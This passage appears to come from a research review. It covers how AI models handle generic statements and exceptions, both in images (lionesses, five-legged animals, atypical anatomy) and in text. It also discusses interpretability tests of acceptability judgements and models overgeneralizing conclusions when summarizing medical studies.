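For *VISaGE*, Frank and Allaway (2025) collected 1,601 photos of exceptions and the same number of typical members, covering 171 kinds. They took the generics from property norms, generated exceptions with GPT-3.5 and searched the web for photos. They checked everything by hand because GPT-3.5 had invented exceptions such as strawberry blonde cheetahs, and the search for "gosling" had returned the actor Ryan Gosling. Tests with photos can cover only visible exceptions, which excludes cases such as an owl with insomnia.

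Each question is about either the kind ("Do lions have manes?") or the individual ("Does this lion have a mane?"). According to Frank and Allaway, models expect the picture and the text both to be relevant, because the two nearly always match in training, and also expect a generic about a kind to be true of its members. These expectations conflict when the photo shows a lioness. A model has to ignore the photo to answer that lions have manes, and set aside the generic to answer that this lion doesn't.

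The table shows the average rate of "yes" answers across 11 models. It uses lions as the example, but the figures cover all the kinds. They are calculated from the published accuracies, counting every wrong answer as the opposite answer.

| Question | Photo of a male lion | Photo of a lioness |
|---|---|---|
| Do lions have manes? | 82% (correct: 100%) | 39% (correct: 100%) |
| Does this lion have a mane? | 79% (correct: 100%) | 29% (correct: 0%) |
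| Do lionesses have manes? | 40% (correct: 0%) | 27% (correct: 0%) |

When the photo showed a lioness, the models answered "yes" 39 percent of the time about lions in general and 29 percent of the time about the lion in the photo. The correct rates were 100 percent and zero. Switching the photo halved the share of "yes" answers about lions in general, though it should have had no effect. The models seem to have answered mostly about the animal in the photo, whichever question they were asked.

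Frank and Allaway conclude that a mismatched picture interferes with a model's knowledge of the kind more than knowledge of the kind interferes with its answers about the individual. The stronger effect is the reverse of the mistake about the three-legged cat.

Their evidence for that mistake is weaker. Accuracy on questions about the individual fell from 79 percent with typical photos to 71 percent with exceptional ones, but four models did better with the exceptional photos. Frank and Allaway speculate that these models treat the question as a hint that something is unusual. A simpler explanation is that these four models may just say "no" more often, because the correct answer about the individual is always "no" for an exceptional photo and "yes" for a typical one. They were also the four least accurate models on "Do lions have manes?" with a typical photo, and four of the five most accurate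 on "Do lionesses have manes?" with a lioness. A preference for "no" can't explain the main result, because "Do lions have manes?" has the same correct answer with either photo.

### Counting legs on altered animals

Models do much worse when the exception is an ordinary animal with one feature changed. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used image generators to add a leg to pictures of 23 birds and 68 mammals. They also altered logos, flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions. The five models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, correctly answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures. When shown animals with an extra leg, the models counted the legs correctly 2 percent of the time and gave the usual number 94 percent of the time. Their average accuracy across all seven types of picture was 17 percent.

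In *VISaGE*, by contrast, models were right about exceptional individuals 71 percent of the time. Guessing gives 50 percent on a yes-or-no question, which accounts for part of the difference. The pictures also differ, since a lioness looks unlike a male lion in several ways and models have plenty of photos of lionesses to learn from, whereas a five-legged puma differs from other pumas only in its number of legs.

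Models seem to give the typical answer more often when the rest of the picture is familiar. Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17 to 38 percent and cut the share of typical answers from 76 to 35 percent. Writing the subject's name on the picture, such as "Adidas" above a logo with a fourth stripe, lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. Telling the models to rely only on what was visible raised accuracy by just 2 points.

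But knowledge from training can't explain all of these errors. Vo and colleagues also made grids in which the number of circles or lines per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The models counted that cell correctly only 22 percent of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers fitted the pattern of the cells around it. The grids were new, so the models must have picked up the pattern from the picture itself.

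The effect of written reasoning is harder to judge. Accuracy rose to about 40 percent as the reasoning got longer, then fell. Vo and colleagues attribute the fall to overthinking, but the models may instead have produced the longest reasoning for the pictures that were hardest for them, in which case the extra reasoning did no harm.

Training on similar questions helps a little. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models to count legs on simple computer-made drawings of birds and four-legged animals. The models got none of the altered animals right before this training and between 22 and 35 percent right after it. They improved less, and less consistently, on other objects, so they seem to have learned to check leg counts rather than typical numbers in general.

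### Unusual anatomy in medical images

Five-legged pumas don't exist, so it is somewhat reasonable for a model with no examples of them in its training data to discount a picture of one. But some people do have unusual anatomy. About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are joined, and about one in 10,000 has organs in a mirror image of the usual layout.

*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) matched 100 images of anatomical variants with 100 images of typical anatomy. The images include X-rays, ultrasound scans and ordinary photographs, and the questions are basic, such as how many kidneys are visible. The average accuracy of 25 models fell from 71 percent on typical images to 28 percent on atypical ones.

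| | Typical images | Atypical images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three medical students (average) | 91% | 83% | 8 points |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 44% | 36 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 40% | 41 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 41% | 26 points |
| MedGemma 4B | 70% | 33% | 37 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44% | 37% | 7 points |

Mayer and colleagues also give the drops for GPT-5, Gemini and Llama as 39 to 51 percent of each model's accuracy on typical images.

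A small gap can mean that a model did badly on both sets, which is why Gemma 3 4B has the smallest one in the table. MedGemma 4B, a medical model with the same architecture, was 26 points more accurate than Gemma on typical anatomy but 4 points less accurate on atypical anatomy, so what it had learned about medicine didn't help it with exceptions.

When the models were wrong, they mostly gave the answer that fits typical anatomy. For patients with a single fused kidney, they answered "two" in 96 percent of cases. For hands with extra fingers, they answered "five" in 74 percent. When Mayer and colleagues warned models about rare variants, most improved by 4 to 14 points, but one got worse. Having three leading models reason more changed their accuracy on atypical images by no more than 4 points.

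When "Unsure" was an option, leading models chose it for only 3.1 percent of the typical images and 2.5 percent of the atypical ones. A hospital that sent only the "unsure" cases to a doctor would therefore miss nearly all of these mistakes.

### Newer models

The models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both from the summer of 2026. It used 554 pairs of pictures. In each pair, one picture showed something with its usual number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears, and the other showed the same thing with a different number, such as a rabbit with four. The models chose from four possible answers.

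The models averaged 91.6 percent accuracy on ordinary pictures and 49.5 percent on altered ones, while people scored 98.9 and 97.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures (96.9 percent) but got only 47.5 percent of the altered ones right. The best score on altered pictures was 64.6 percent, from Gemma 4 31B. In about three quarters of all errors on altered pictures, models answered with the usual number.

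Models got 2 percent right in Vo and colleagues' test and 50 percent on the new pictures, but the two sets of pictures are too different for these scores to measure improvement. Many of the new pictures have larger changes, such as a giraffe with five heads. They also include buildings, on which models got 82 percent right, compared with 20 percent on insects and similar animals.

Models gave the usual number of parts 22 to 36 percent of the time when the picture had extra parts, but 64 to 67 percent of the time when parts were missing. Exceptions lack a property, so the pictures with missing parts are the closer comparison, and the average over all the pictures probably understates the problem for exceptions.

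Alzahrani and colleagues switched off written reasoning for the main test. When they switched it on in four of the models, scores rose by only about 4 points on average, but they didn't try this with GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5. Companies have since released stronger models, and we can't tell from these scores how large the gap is for those models.

Other tasks have a similar gap. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that accuracy was lower on altered pictures than on ordinary ones, by 47 points for questions about direction and 42 points for questions about spatial relations. It also found that solved examples in the prompt can help. But Vo and colleagues had found that examples of animals with abnormal legs didn't help o4-mini, whose responses sometimes expressed doubt about the labels.

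### Failing to see and failing to use what is seen

A model that answers "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged puma has may have missed the extra leg, or detected it and answered "four" anyway. To test which, Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal states of a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones. The classifier was right 95 percent of the time using the output of the part that processes images, and 89 percent using the last layer of the part that processes language. The model itself was right 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing, because it answered "four" for almost every picture.

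This suggests that the information was available and the model didn't use it. However, only the five-legged animals had gone through the editing step that added a leg, so the classifier may have partly learned to detect signs of editing. The model also scored only 66 percent at telling four rectangles from five, even though there is no typical number of rectangles to bias its answer, so some of its errors with legs are probably due to difficulty with counting.

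*CounterCount* gives further evidence that models underuse what they detect. In two models, the parts to be counted received 20 and 35 percent more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. Artificially increasing attention to those parts raised accuracy in all 14 models whose internals were accessible. But the average gain was only 3.3 points, even with the best of 12 settings for each model, so a lack of attention to the right place explains only some of the errors. Replacing a word like "parrot" in the question with "animal" made almost no difference, which suggests that the picture triggers the typical answer even without the name.

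These methods work for visible properties. A photo of a kakapo doesn't show that it can't fly, so the model has to recognize the bird and then recall the fact. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) separate these steps with extra questions. To check recognition, they ask whether the picture shows the right species and, in separate prompts, whether it shows each of three wrong ones. The model has to get all four right, so one that always says "yes" fails. If it recognizes the species but answers the original question wrongly, they ask that question again with the species named. For the kakapo, the results would suggest the following.

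| Is this a kakapo? | Can this bird fly? | Can kakapos fly? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the check | Yes | not needed | The model didn't recognize the bird |
| Passes | Yes | No | It has the fact but didn't recall it from the picture |
| Passes | Yes | Yes | It lacks the fact, or the generic overrides it |

The study used this method to test four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on about 7,000 factual questions about plants, animals, celebrities, landmarks and similar subjects. For plants and animals, the models failed to recognize the subject in 6 to 26 percent of cases. In 13 to 21 percent, they recognized it but could answer only when the question named it. In 51 to 64 percent, they recognized it but answered wrongly even when the question named it. These shares aren't typical of everyday questions, because the researchers had removed every question that any of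 the models could answer with a blank picture.

The categories are also less clear-cut than they look. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* acknowledges that a model can pass the recognition check and still represent the species too vaguely to recall facts about it. Naming the kind also won't help when the exception is an individual, such as a three-legged cat, because the word "cat" doesn't indicate the missing leg. In *VISaGE*, naming the exception in the question ("Does this lioness have a mane?") raised accuracy only from 71 to 74 percent, so recognizing the subkind was probably not the main difficulty there.

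### What training on pictures adds

Most vision-language models start as text-only models that developers train further on pictures and text. Researchers can therefore test whether the extra training changes what a model knows about kinds. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared seven text-only models with their vision-trained versions, giving both only text.

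Their test, TaxonomiGQA, gives a model a written description of a scene and yes-or-no questions about the things in it. It replaces a word in the question with a wider category, so that a question about a dog becomes one about a canine or an animal. Each question comes with four others in which the category is wrong, and a model has to answer all five correctly to score. The vision-trained version did better in six of the seven model pairs.

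When Qin and colleagues asked directly whether a cat is an animal, though, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. Their internal representations of the category hierarchy were also nearly the same, with correlations of at least 0.95 within each pair. The extra training seems to have made the models better at using the information they already had about categories, without changing that information much.

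The same pattern appeared with Rodriguez and colleagues' questions about whether robins are "daxable" if birds are. The vision-trained version did substantially better in five of the seven pairs. Some of the improvement may come from extra practice at answering questions rather than from the pictures. But early evidence suggests that the pictures matter, since the vision-trained models did especially well when a thing looks like other members of its category. If they do, the training should help more with robins than with penguins, which look less like other birds.

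## Finding out what a model's judgement rests on

A model that accepts "ducks lay eggs" and rejects "Canadians are right-handed" agrees with most people, but perhaps not for the same reasons. Its judgements may depend on how common each property is, how characteristic it is of the kind, or just how often people write such sentences. Researchers can measure these factors separately and check which ones predict the model's judgements. They can also change the model's internal states and see whether its judgements change.

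### Telling characteristic properties from common ones

Characteristic properties, such as airplanes having wings, are usually more prevalent than merely common ones, such as airplanes having passengers. A model that tracked only prevalence could therefore seem to distinguish the two. To rule this out, researchers hold prevalence constant, in effect testing whether the model's ratings still separate the two types among equally common properties.

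Hu and colleagues did this for eight models, using the same 208 generics that they had asked Americans to rate. People's ratings of sentences like "because they are airplanes, airplanes have wings" had passed this test.

Six of the models, including BERT and GPT-2, had no training in answering questions. For these, the researchers compared the vectors (lists of numbers) that a model uses to represent a kind, such as "airplane", and a property, such as "have wings". A kind's vector was more similar to the vectors for its characteristic properties than to those for its merely common ones, but the difference largely disappeared when they held prevalence constant.

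GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the "because" sentences directly, 15 times each. With prevalence held constant, GPT-4's ratings clearly separated the two types (t = 5.18), while GPT-3.5's barely did (t = 2.05, where values below about 2 could easily be chance). GPT-4's ratings also matched people's most closely on individual kinds, with a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.49 for GPT-3.5 and 0.21 to 0.28 for the BERT-type models.

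Some psychologists, including Prasada, have argued that nobody could learn this distinction from associations alone, because "airplanes have wings" and "airplanes have passengers" have the same form. GPT-4 is good evidence against that claim, although people may still learn the distinction in some other way. The study is less convincing about when models acquired the distinction. The older models never processed the word "because", so their failure may be partly due to a difference in the test.

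*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* includes a harder test of twelve newer models. It compares sentences like "ducks lay eggs" with sentences like "cars have radios". People estimated the average prevalence at 69 percent for the first type and 74 percent for the second, so a model that relied on prevalence should rate the second type as more characteristic. Seven of the twelve models rated the first type as more characteristic, even after the researchers controlled for each model's own prevalence estimates. Qwen2.5 7B was one of the seven and the larger Llama 3.1 70B was not, so size alone doesn't decide the result. The test had only twelve sentences of each type, though, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the cutoff so narrowly that a few more sentences might have changed its result.

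### How much prevalence and cue validity explain

The same study used these twelve models for a much broader comparison with people. Six had 7 to 9 billion parameters, four were larger and answered directly, and two reasoned before answering. Each model rated Ryu's 84 sentences and 732 from ConGen, the collection of natural generics, for acceptability, prevalence and cue validity.

The researchers then calculated how much of the variance in each model's acceptability ratings is explained by its prevalence and cue validity ratings. If the figure were 100 percent, those two ratings would predict the acceptability ratings exactly. These are some of the results for Ryu's 64 sentences that describe a feature.

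| | Correlation with people's acceptability ratings | Variance explained by prevalence and cue validity |
|---|---|---|
| People | | 55% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.83 | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66 | 3% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 0.58 | 12% |

A model's agreement with people is a poor guide to how it reached its ratings. GPT-4.1 agreed with people about as closely as Llama 3.1 70B did, but prevalence and cue validity explained less than half as much of GPT-4.1's ratings as of Llama's. Gemini 2.5 Flash also agreed with people fairly well, though its own estimates of the two factors explained almost none of its ratings.

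The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because the human figure comes from averages over many volunteers, while each model gave one whole number per question. Random variation in single answers lowers the share that any factor can explain. The two factors predicted the models' acceptability ratings better when the researchers used people's prevalence and cue validity ratings in place of the models' own.

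In people, prevalence matters less when cue validity is high. The researchers tested each model for this pattern in four ways, which gave 48 estimates. Of these, 43 were in the same direction as in people, but only 14 were statistically significant. This is good evidence that models as a group combine the two factors roughly as people do, but little evidence about any one model.

A model may also use a factor even when the measured link between that factor and acceptability is weak. For ConGen sentences that place one kind inside another, prevalence predicted acceptability less well than for Ryu's sentences. When the researchers kept only the half of these sentences on which the models agreed most about prevalence, the link became stronger in all twelve models. Prevalence may matter just as much for the other half but be harder to estimate.

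### Four more factors

Since so much variance remained unexplained, the researchers asked each model about four more factors:

- whether the property is characteristic of the kind or merely common in it
- how striking it is, meaning how alarming, dangerous or noteworthy
- factuality, or how factually accurate the sentence is
- overreach, or whether the sentence claims more than is warranted.

The first two come from psychology, and the other two from the small models' explanations, which often rejected a generic as inaccurate or too broad. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its rating, but the researchers used the explanations only to find factors worth testing.

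On Ryu's feature sentences, eleven of the twelve models favoured characteristic properties even after the researchers accounted for prevalence and cue validity. Adding these two factors raised the variance explained in Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings from 3 to 50 percent. This model gave higher ratings when a property was characteristic and, to a lesser extent, lower ratings when it was striking. Most of the larger models also rejected "Canadians are right-handed", even though most Canadians are, and nearly all the models rated right-handedness as not characteristic of Canadians.

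Every model identified sentences like "mosquitoes carry malaria" as the most striking, but this didn't make any model reliably more likely to accept them. On Leslie's view, a striking property should increase acceptance most when it is rare, but no model showed that pattern. Hermans and colleagues similarly found that danger barely affected people's judgements. Only twelve of Ryu's sentences were chosen for being striking, so the test could easily have missed a small effect.

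Factuality predicted acceptability best in almost every model, and on ConGen it often doubled the variance explained. Overreach mattered less and mostly lowered acceptability. For ConGen's feature sentences, the share of variance explained by all six factors ranged from 68 percent for Qwen2.5 72B to only 10 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the two reasoning models. Some of the gap may arise because ConGen's sentences come from real text and most are probably acceptable. A model that gives nearly all of them the top rating leaves little variation to explain.

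### Does truth explain acceptance?

Models distinguish between factuality and acceptability, since they rejected up to a quarter of the sentences they rated as accurate. Five of the six small models rejected "knives cut people", although all six rated it as accurate. The researchers suggest that safety training may have made small models reluctant to endorse such statements. That can't be the full explanation, because the same models accepted "car crashes kill people".

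"Engineers are male" shows the opposite combination. The models agreed with people that most engineers are male, but rated the sentence as inaccurate and as claiming too much. People also reject it. Both the models' ratings and people's could be explained by the lack of any real connection between engineering and being male, or by a reluctance to stereotype.

The six factors overlap a lot. For GPT-4.1 on ConGen's feature sentences, the four factors from psychology explained 20 percent of the variance, and all six explained 49 percent. Factuality and overreach alone could account for nearly all of the 20 percent explained by the other four. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* concludes that prevalence and the other human factors affect acceptability largely through a judgment of whether the sentence is true.

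That is plausible, but the overlap can't show which judgement comes first. A model might find a sentence acceptable because the property is common, then rate it as accurate because it is acceptable. The factuality and acceptability questions are also very similar. Both quote the whole sentence and ask for a number from −3 to +3, whereas the question about characteristic properties names the kind and the property separately. Factuality may predict acceptability so well partly because the model is answering nearly the same question twice. The study used only one wording for each factor, so we can't tell how much the wording contributed.

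The result also doesn't show that models rely on truth more than people do, because nobody asked the volunteers about factuality. They might well have accepted the sentences they thought were true. And theories of generics disagree about what makes a generic true. Knowing that a model accepts "ducks lay eggs" because it judges the sentence to be true doesn't explain why it makes that judgement when most ducks don't lay eggs.

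### Pushing the hidden state

Ratings show which factors go together, but not which ones a model uses. To find that out, the researchers studied the hidden state, the vector that a model computes at each token and passes from one layer to the next. They adapted a method from *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024), which found a direction in the hidden state that corresponds to a person's birth year. Moving the state along this direction changed models' answers to questions like whether Cristiano was born before Messi.

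The version for generics used the six small models, whose hidden states are accessible, and the ConGen sentences that describe a feature. It has three steps.

First, the model reads the question about one factor, such as prevalence, for each sentence, and the researchers record its hidden state h. They then fit the equation

h ≈ m + r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + … + r₆d₆

where m is a constant vector, r₁ to r₆ are the model's ratings of the sentence on the six factors, and d₁ to d₆ are the directions to be found. If r₁ is prevalence, then d₁ is how the hidden state changes when prevalence goes up by one unit and the other five ratings stay the same. The researchers keep d₁ and repeat the process with the question about each other factor.

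Second, the model reads the question about acceptability, and the researchers add a multiple of d₁ to its hidden state at one layer. The largest vector they add is as long as the typical distance between a hidden state and the average hidden state.

Third, the model finishes processing the prompt, and the researchers measure how much its expected (probability-weighted) rating has changed. They do this for 200 sentences and compare the result with the effect of a push of the same length in a random direction.

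The shared rating scale causes a problem because, just before answering, a model's hidden state partly encodes the number it is about to give. A "prevalence" direction taken from that point might only represent a high number, in which case it would raise acceptability ratings whatever the question was about. The researchers therefore recorded and changed the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had read the instructions about the scale.

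Overreach provides a further check because a high overreach rating is a criticism of the sentence. Pushing a model along the overreach direction should therefore lower acceptability, whereas a direction that meant "give a high number" would raise it. The push lowered acceptability in all six models, which is strong evidence that the directions encode more than a number.

### Swapping positions between sentences

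A push can be far larger than any difference that occurs naturally. Suppose a hidden state has 100 numbers, each of which typically differs from its average by 1. The typical distance from the average state is then √100 = 10. A full push moves the state all 10 units along a single direction, where two sentences might normally differ by only 1 or 2. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, which can make this gap larger.

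Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured this for two tasks, putting verbs into the past tense and translating into Spanish. The pushes that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the natural change in the hidden state. Pushes reduced to the natural size had almost no effect.

The study of generics deals with this by also swapping positions. A sentence's position along a direction is a single number p, which the researchers get by projecting the hidden state onto the direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the formula for a swap of this kind:

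new h = h + (p of the other sentence − p of this sentence) × v

where v is the direction scaled to length 1. If one sentence is at 1 and another is at 4, the first gets 3 × v added to its hidden state, and everything else about that state remains the same.

The researchers moved each sentence in the bottom quarter for a factor to the position of a randomly chosen sentence in the top quarter, and vice versa. The score is the change for the sentences they moved up minus the change for those they moved down. A score of 1.8 could mean that the first group rose by 0.9 points and the second fell by 0.9.

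This table gives the lowest and highest results among the six models, in points on the seven-point scale.

| Direction | Effect of a full push | Effect of swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.59 to 2.50 | 0.05 to 1.79 |
| Prevalence | 0.47 to 1.82 | 0.11 to 0.72 |
| Cue validity | 0.30 to 1.81 | 0.04 to 0.58 |
| Characteristic | 0.18 to 1.52 | 0.00 to 0.40 |
| Striking | 0.22 to 0.51 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
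| Overreach | −0.88 to −0.11 | −0.58 to 0.00 |
| Random | −0.09 to 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.02 |

In the row for striking properties, pushing along the direction clearly raised acceptability, but swaps barely changed it. A tester who used only pushes might have concluded that models accept generics because they are about dangerous things, a conclusion the ratings don't support.

Factuality had the largest swap effect in five of the six models. In Gemma 2 9B, its effect was too small to distinguish from zero, even though Gemma's judgements matched people's more closely than those of any other small model.

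The comparison between factors is somewhat biased towards factuality, because the researchers made it at the layer where pushing along the factuality direction had the greatest effect. The other factors might have had larger effects at other layers. In Mistral 7B, though, the swap effect was 1.79 for factuality and 0.68 for prevalence, and the choice of layer may not fully explain that gap.

### Whether a direction means what its label suggests

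Random directions had almost no effect, so the fitted directions don't work just by disturbing the model. But this control doesn't show that a direction represents the factor it is named after. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, added random perpendicular vectors to directions for traits such as politeness and found that the effect on the models' text hardly changed. Many different directions can therefore have much the same effect, and the one researchers find may not be the one the model uses.

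Swaps can also make a model appear to use information that it doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a method that linked a direction separating men from women with an unrelated one that changes the verb. This made it look as though a small model used the gender of a sentence's subject to decide whether the verb should be singular or plural, as in "the man is" but "the woman are". In another model, they found a direction that seemed to carry the one in two-digit addition. Changing the part of the hidden state that contained this direction could change the answer, but the model hardly needed that part, since removing it lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent.

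This is less likely to have happened with the generics, because their directions came from ratings of each factor, while Sutter and colleagues trained theirs to make swaps succeed. Makelov and colleagues also argue that such illusions are less likely in hidden states passed between layers, which the generics study used, than in the states inside some of a layer's components. But Sutter and colleagues found their examples in hidden states passed between layers, and they suspect that directions fitted in other ways could have the same problem.

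A swap can also create a hidden state that the model would never produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with states that lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. Similarly, a hidden state for "ducks are female" with the factuality position of "ducks lay eggs" may not match the state for any real sentence. Grant and colleagues point out that such states are sometimes harmless, depending on what the researchers want to conclude from them.

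The factuality direction may not apply to every kind of statement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in early layers, directions fitted to plain statements classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true. This did not happen in the middle layers, where the generics study made its changes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that some truth directions work across many subjects and others only in one. A tester could fit the factuality direction to sentences like "birds fly" and check whether it works on "penguins don't fly".

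All the internal evidence comes from six small models, and each comparison used only one layer and one token position. The researchers also assumed that each factor corresponds to a single direction in the hidden states. They had no access to the hidden states of GPT-4.1 or the reasoning models, which may work differently.

Removing each direction would be a useful next step. If a model's acceptability ratings stay the same without the prevalence direction, they probably don't depend on it, although other parts of the model can sometimes compensate for its removal.

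Another test would follow Shih and colleagues, who trained a model to track a state through a series of moves. When they changed the stored state, the model usually applied the next move to the new state, whichever move came next. Their change had therefore altered something the model went on to use, rather than just pushing it towards a particular answer. For generics, a tester could push "ducks lay eggs" along the prevalence direction and check whether the model also becomes more willing to accept "most ducks lay eggs". If the model combines prevalence and cue validity as people do, the push should also have less effect on sentences with high cue validity.

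## Checking the generalizations in what models write

Many people ask chatbots to summarize medical studies. In these summaries, the model writes its own generics, and these can affect which treatments people use. They are easier to check than the generics in most tests, because a summary has a source to compare it with.

### How a trial becomes a generic

The trial in this table is an invented test of a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Each sentence is a shorter version of the one above it.

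| Sentence | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Among people aged 50 to 75 with a previous heart attack, 8 percent of those who took the statin had a cardiovascular event within five years, compared with 10 percent of those who took a placebo | |
| The statin reduced cardiovascular events in people with a previous heart attack | Size of the effect, ages, duration, placebo |
| The statin reduced cardiovascular events in this trial | The rest of the population |
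| Statins reduce cardiovascular events | The past tense, and the limits to one drug and one trial |

The first three sentences are true of the trial, and only the last makes a claim about people who weren't in it and drugs nobody in it took. A healthy 30-year-old could easily think that last sentence applies to her, and she wouldn't learn from it that the drug spared only about two people in every hundred.

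*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives real examples. In one, researchers concluded from a trial that weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. The summary kept the population but left out the doses, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index. It also added "safe", which wasn't in the researchers' conclusion.

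### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Most were of 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. The other 600 were of full medical articles. Two experts coded each original and each summary as "generalized" if its conclusions included any of the following:

- a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective"
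- a result in the present tense
- a recommendation, such as that doctors should offer a treatment.

A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and mostly agreed.

The only abstracts the newer models summarized were the medical ones, 20 percent of which already had a generalized conclusion. The table shows the share of summaries that had a generalized conclusion, after a simple request for a summary and after a request that also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

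| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The general science abstracts were less useful for this comparison because 88 of the 100 were already generalized, which left little for a summary to broaden.

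Peters and Chin-Yee also report odds ratios, which make the difference look larger than these percentages do. The odds are the number of texts with a generalized conclusion divided by the number without one. They are 89/11, or about 8.1, for Llama 3.3 and 20/80, or 0.25, for the original abstracts. Llama 3.3's odds are therefore about 32 times as high (39 times in the study's adjusted estimate), but its share of generalized texts is only about four and a half times as high.

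The study recommends Claude for summarizing science because none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. This evidence is weak for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because its rate was twice that of the originals and almost the same as that of ChatGPT-4.5, which the study lists among the models that did differ significantly. The p-values were 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5, on either side of the usual cutoff of 0.05, and neither met the stricter cutoff of 0.025 that the study had set for this comparison.

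The coding was also strict enough to count a change of tense as an overgeneralization. One original conclusion was that bariatric surgery "was associated" with less cancer in adults with obesity, compared with no surgery. DeepSeek's summary kept the population and the comparison but changed "was" to "is". The rates therefore show how many summaries need checking, and fewer than that would mislead a patient.

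Still, most of the changes broadened the conclusions. With the simple request, GPT-4 Turbo broadened the conclusions of 41 of the 200 abstracts and narrowed those of only 8. Its most common change was to add a generic where the original had none.

Experts write short summaries of medical research for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*, and these were not significantly more general than the full articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were almost five times as high in models' summaries of the same articles as in the experts'. This doesn't show that models are worse than people in general, since press offices and marketing departments, as Peters and Chin-Yee note, have stronger reasons to exaggerate than these experts do.

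### Why asking for accuracy didn't help

Asking models to be accurate nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model in the table that improved. Telling models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference overall, although DeepSeek's rate of generalized conclusions rose from 46 to 68 percent.

Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that asking for accuracy backfired, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. A simpler possible explanation is that the request didn't mention scope. "Bariatric surgery is associated with less cancer" isn't obviously inaccurate, so a model could follow the instruction and still write it. Like the scoring rules that reward guessing, training on human ratings may favour confident, widely applicable answers.

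Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the system picks each token. Lowering it from 0.7 to zero reduced the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76 percent. But most people use chatbots through websites that don't let them change this setting.

All of these models date from March 2025 or earlier, so their rates are a poor guide to current models.

### How people and models rate the same findings

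A summary can also mislead when readers take a generic more broadly than its author meant it. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested this with 192 laypeople, who had at most a bachelor's degree, and 240 people with postgraduate degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. Each person read 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent papers. Six were generics, six were in the past tense, and six were hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". People rated how widely each finding applied, from only the people studied to all people, and how credible it was, both on five-point scales. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each answered the survey 50 times.

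The table shows how each group's average ratings of the generics differed from those of laypeople, in points on the scale.

| Group | How widely the finding applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Experts in other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, so knowing the field seems to matter more than having an advanced degree. The researchers had predicted that laypeople would give higher ratings than the models, but both models gave the higher ratings.

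The models may still be right. The conclusions included "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", which has far more evidence behind it than a single paper, and DeepSeek often cited related research in its explanations. The survey also didn't separate how broad a sentence sounds from how broadly the finding applies. Fifty runs of one model show how consistent it is rather than what 50 independent readers would conclude.

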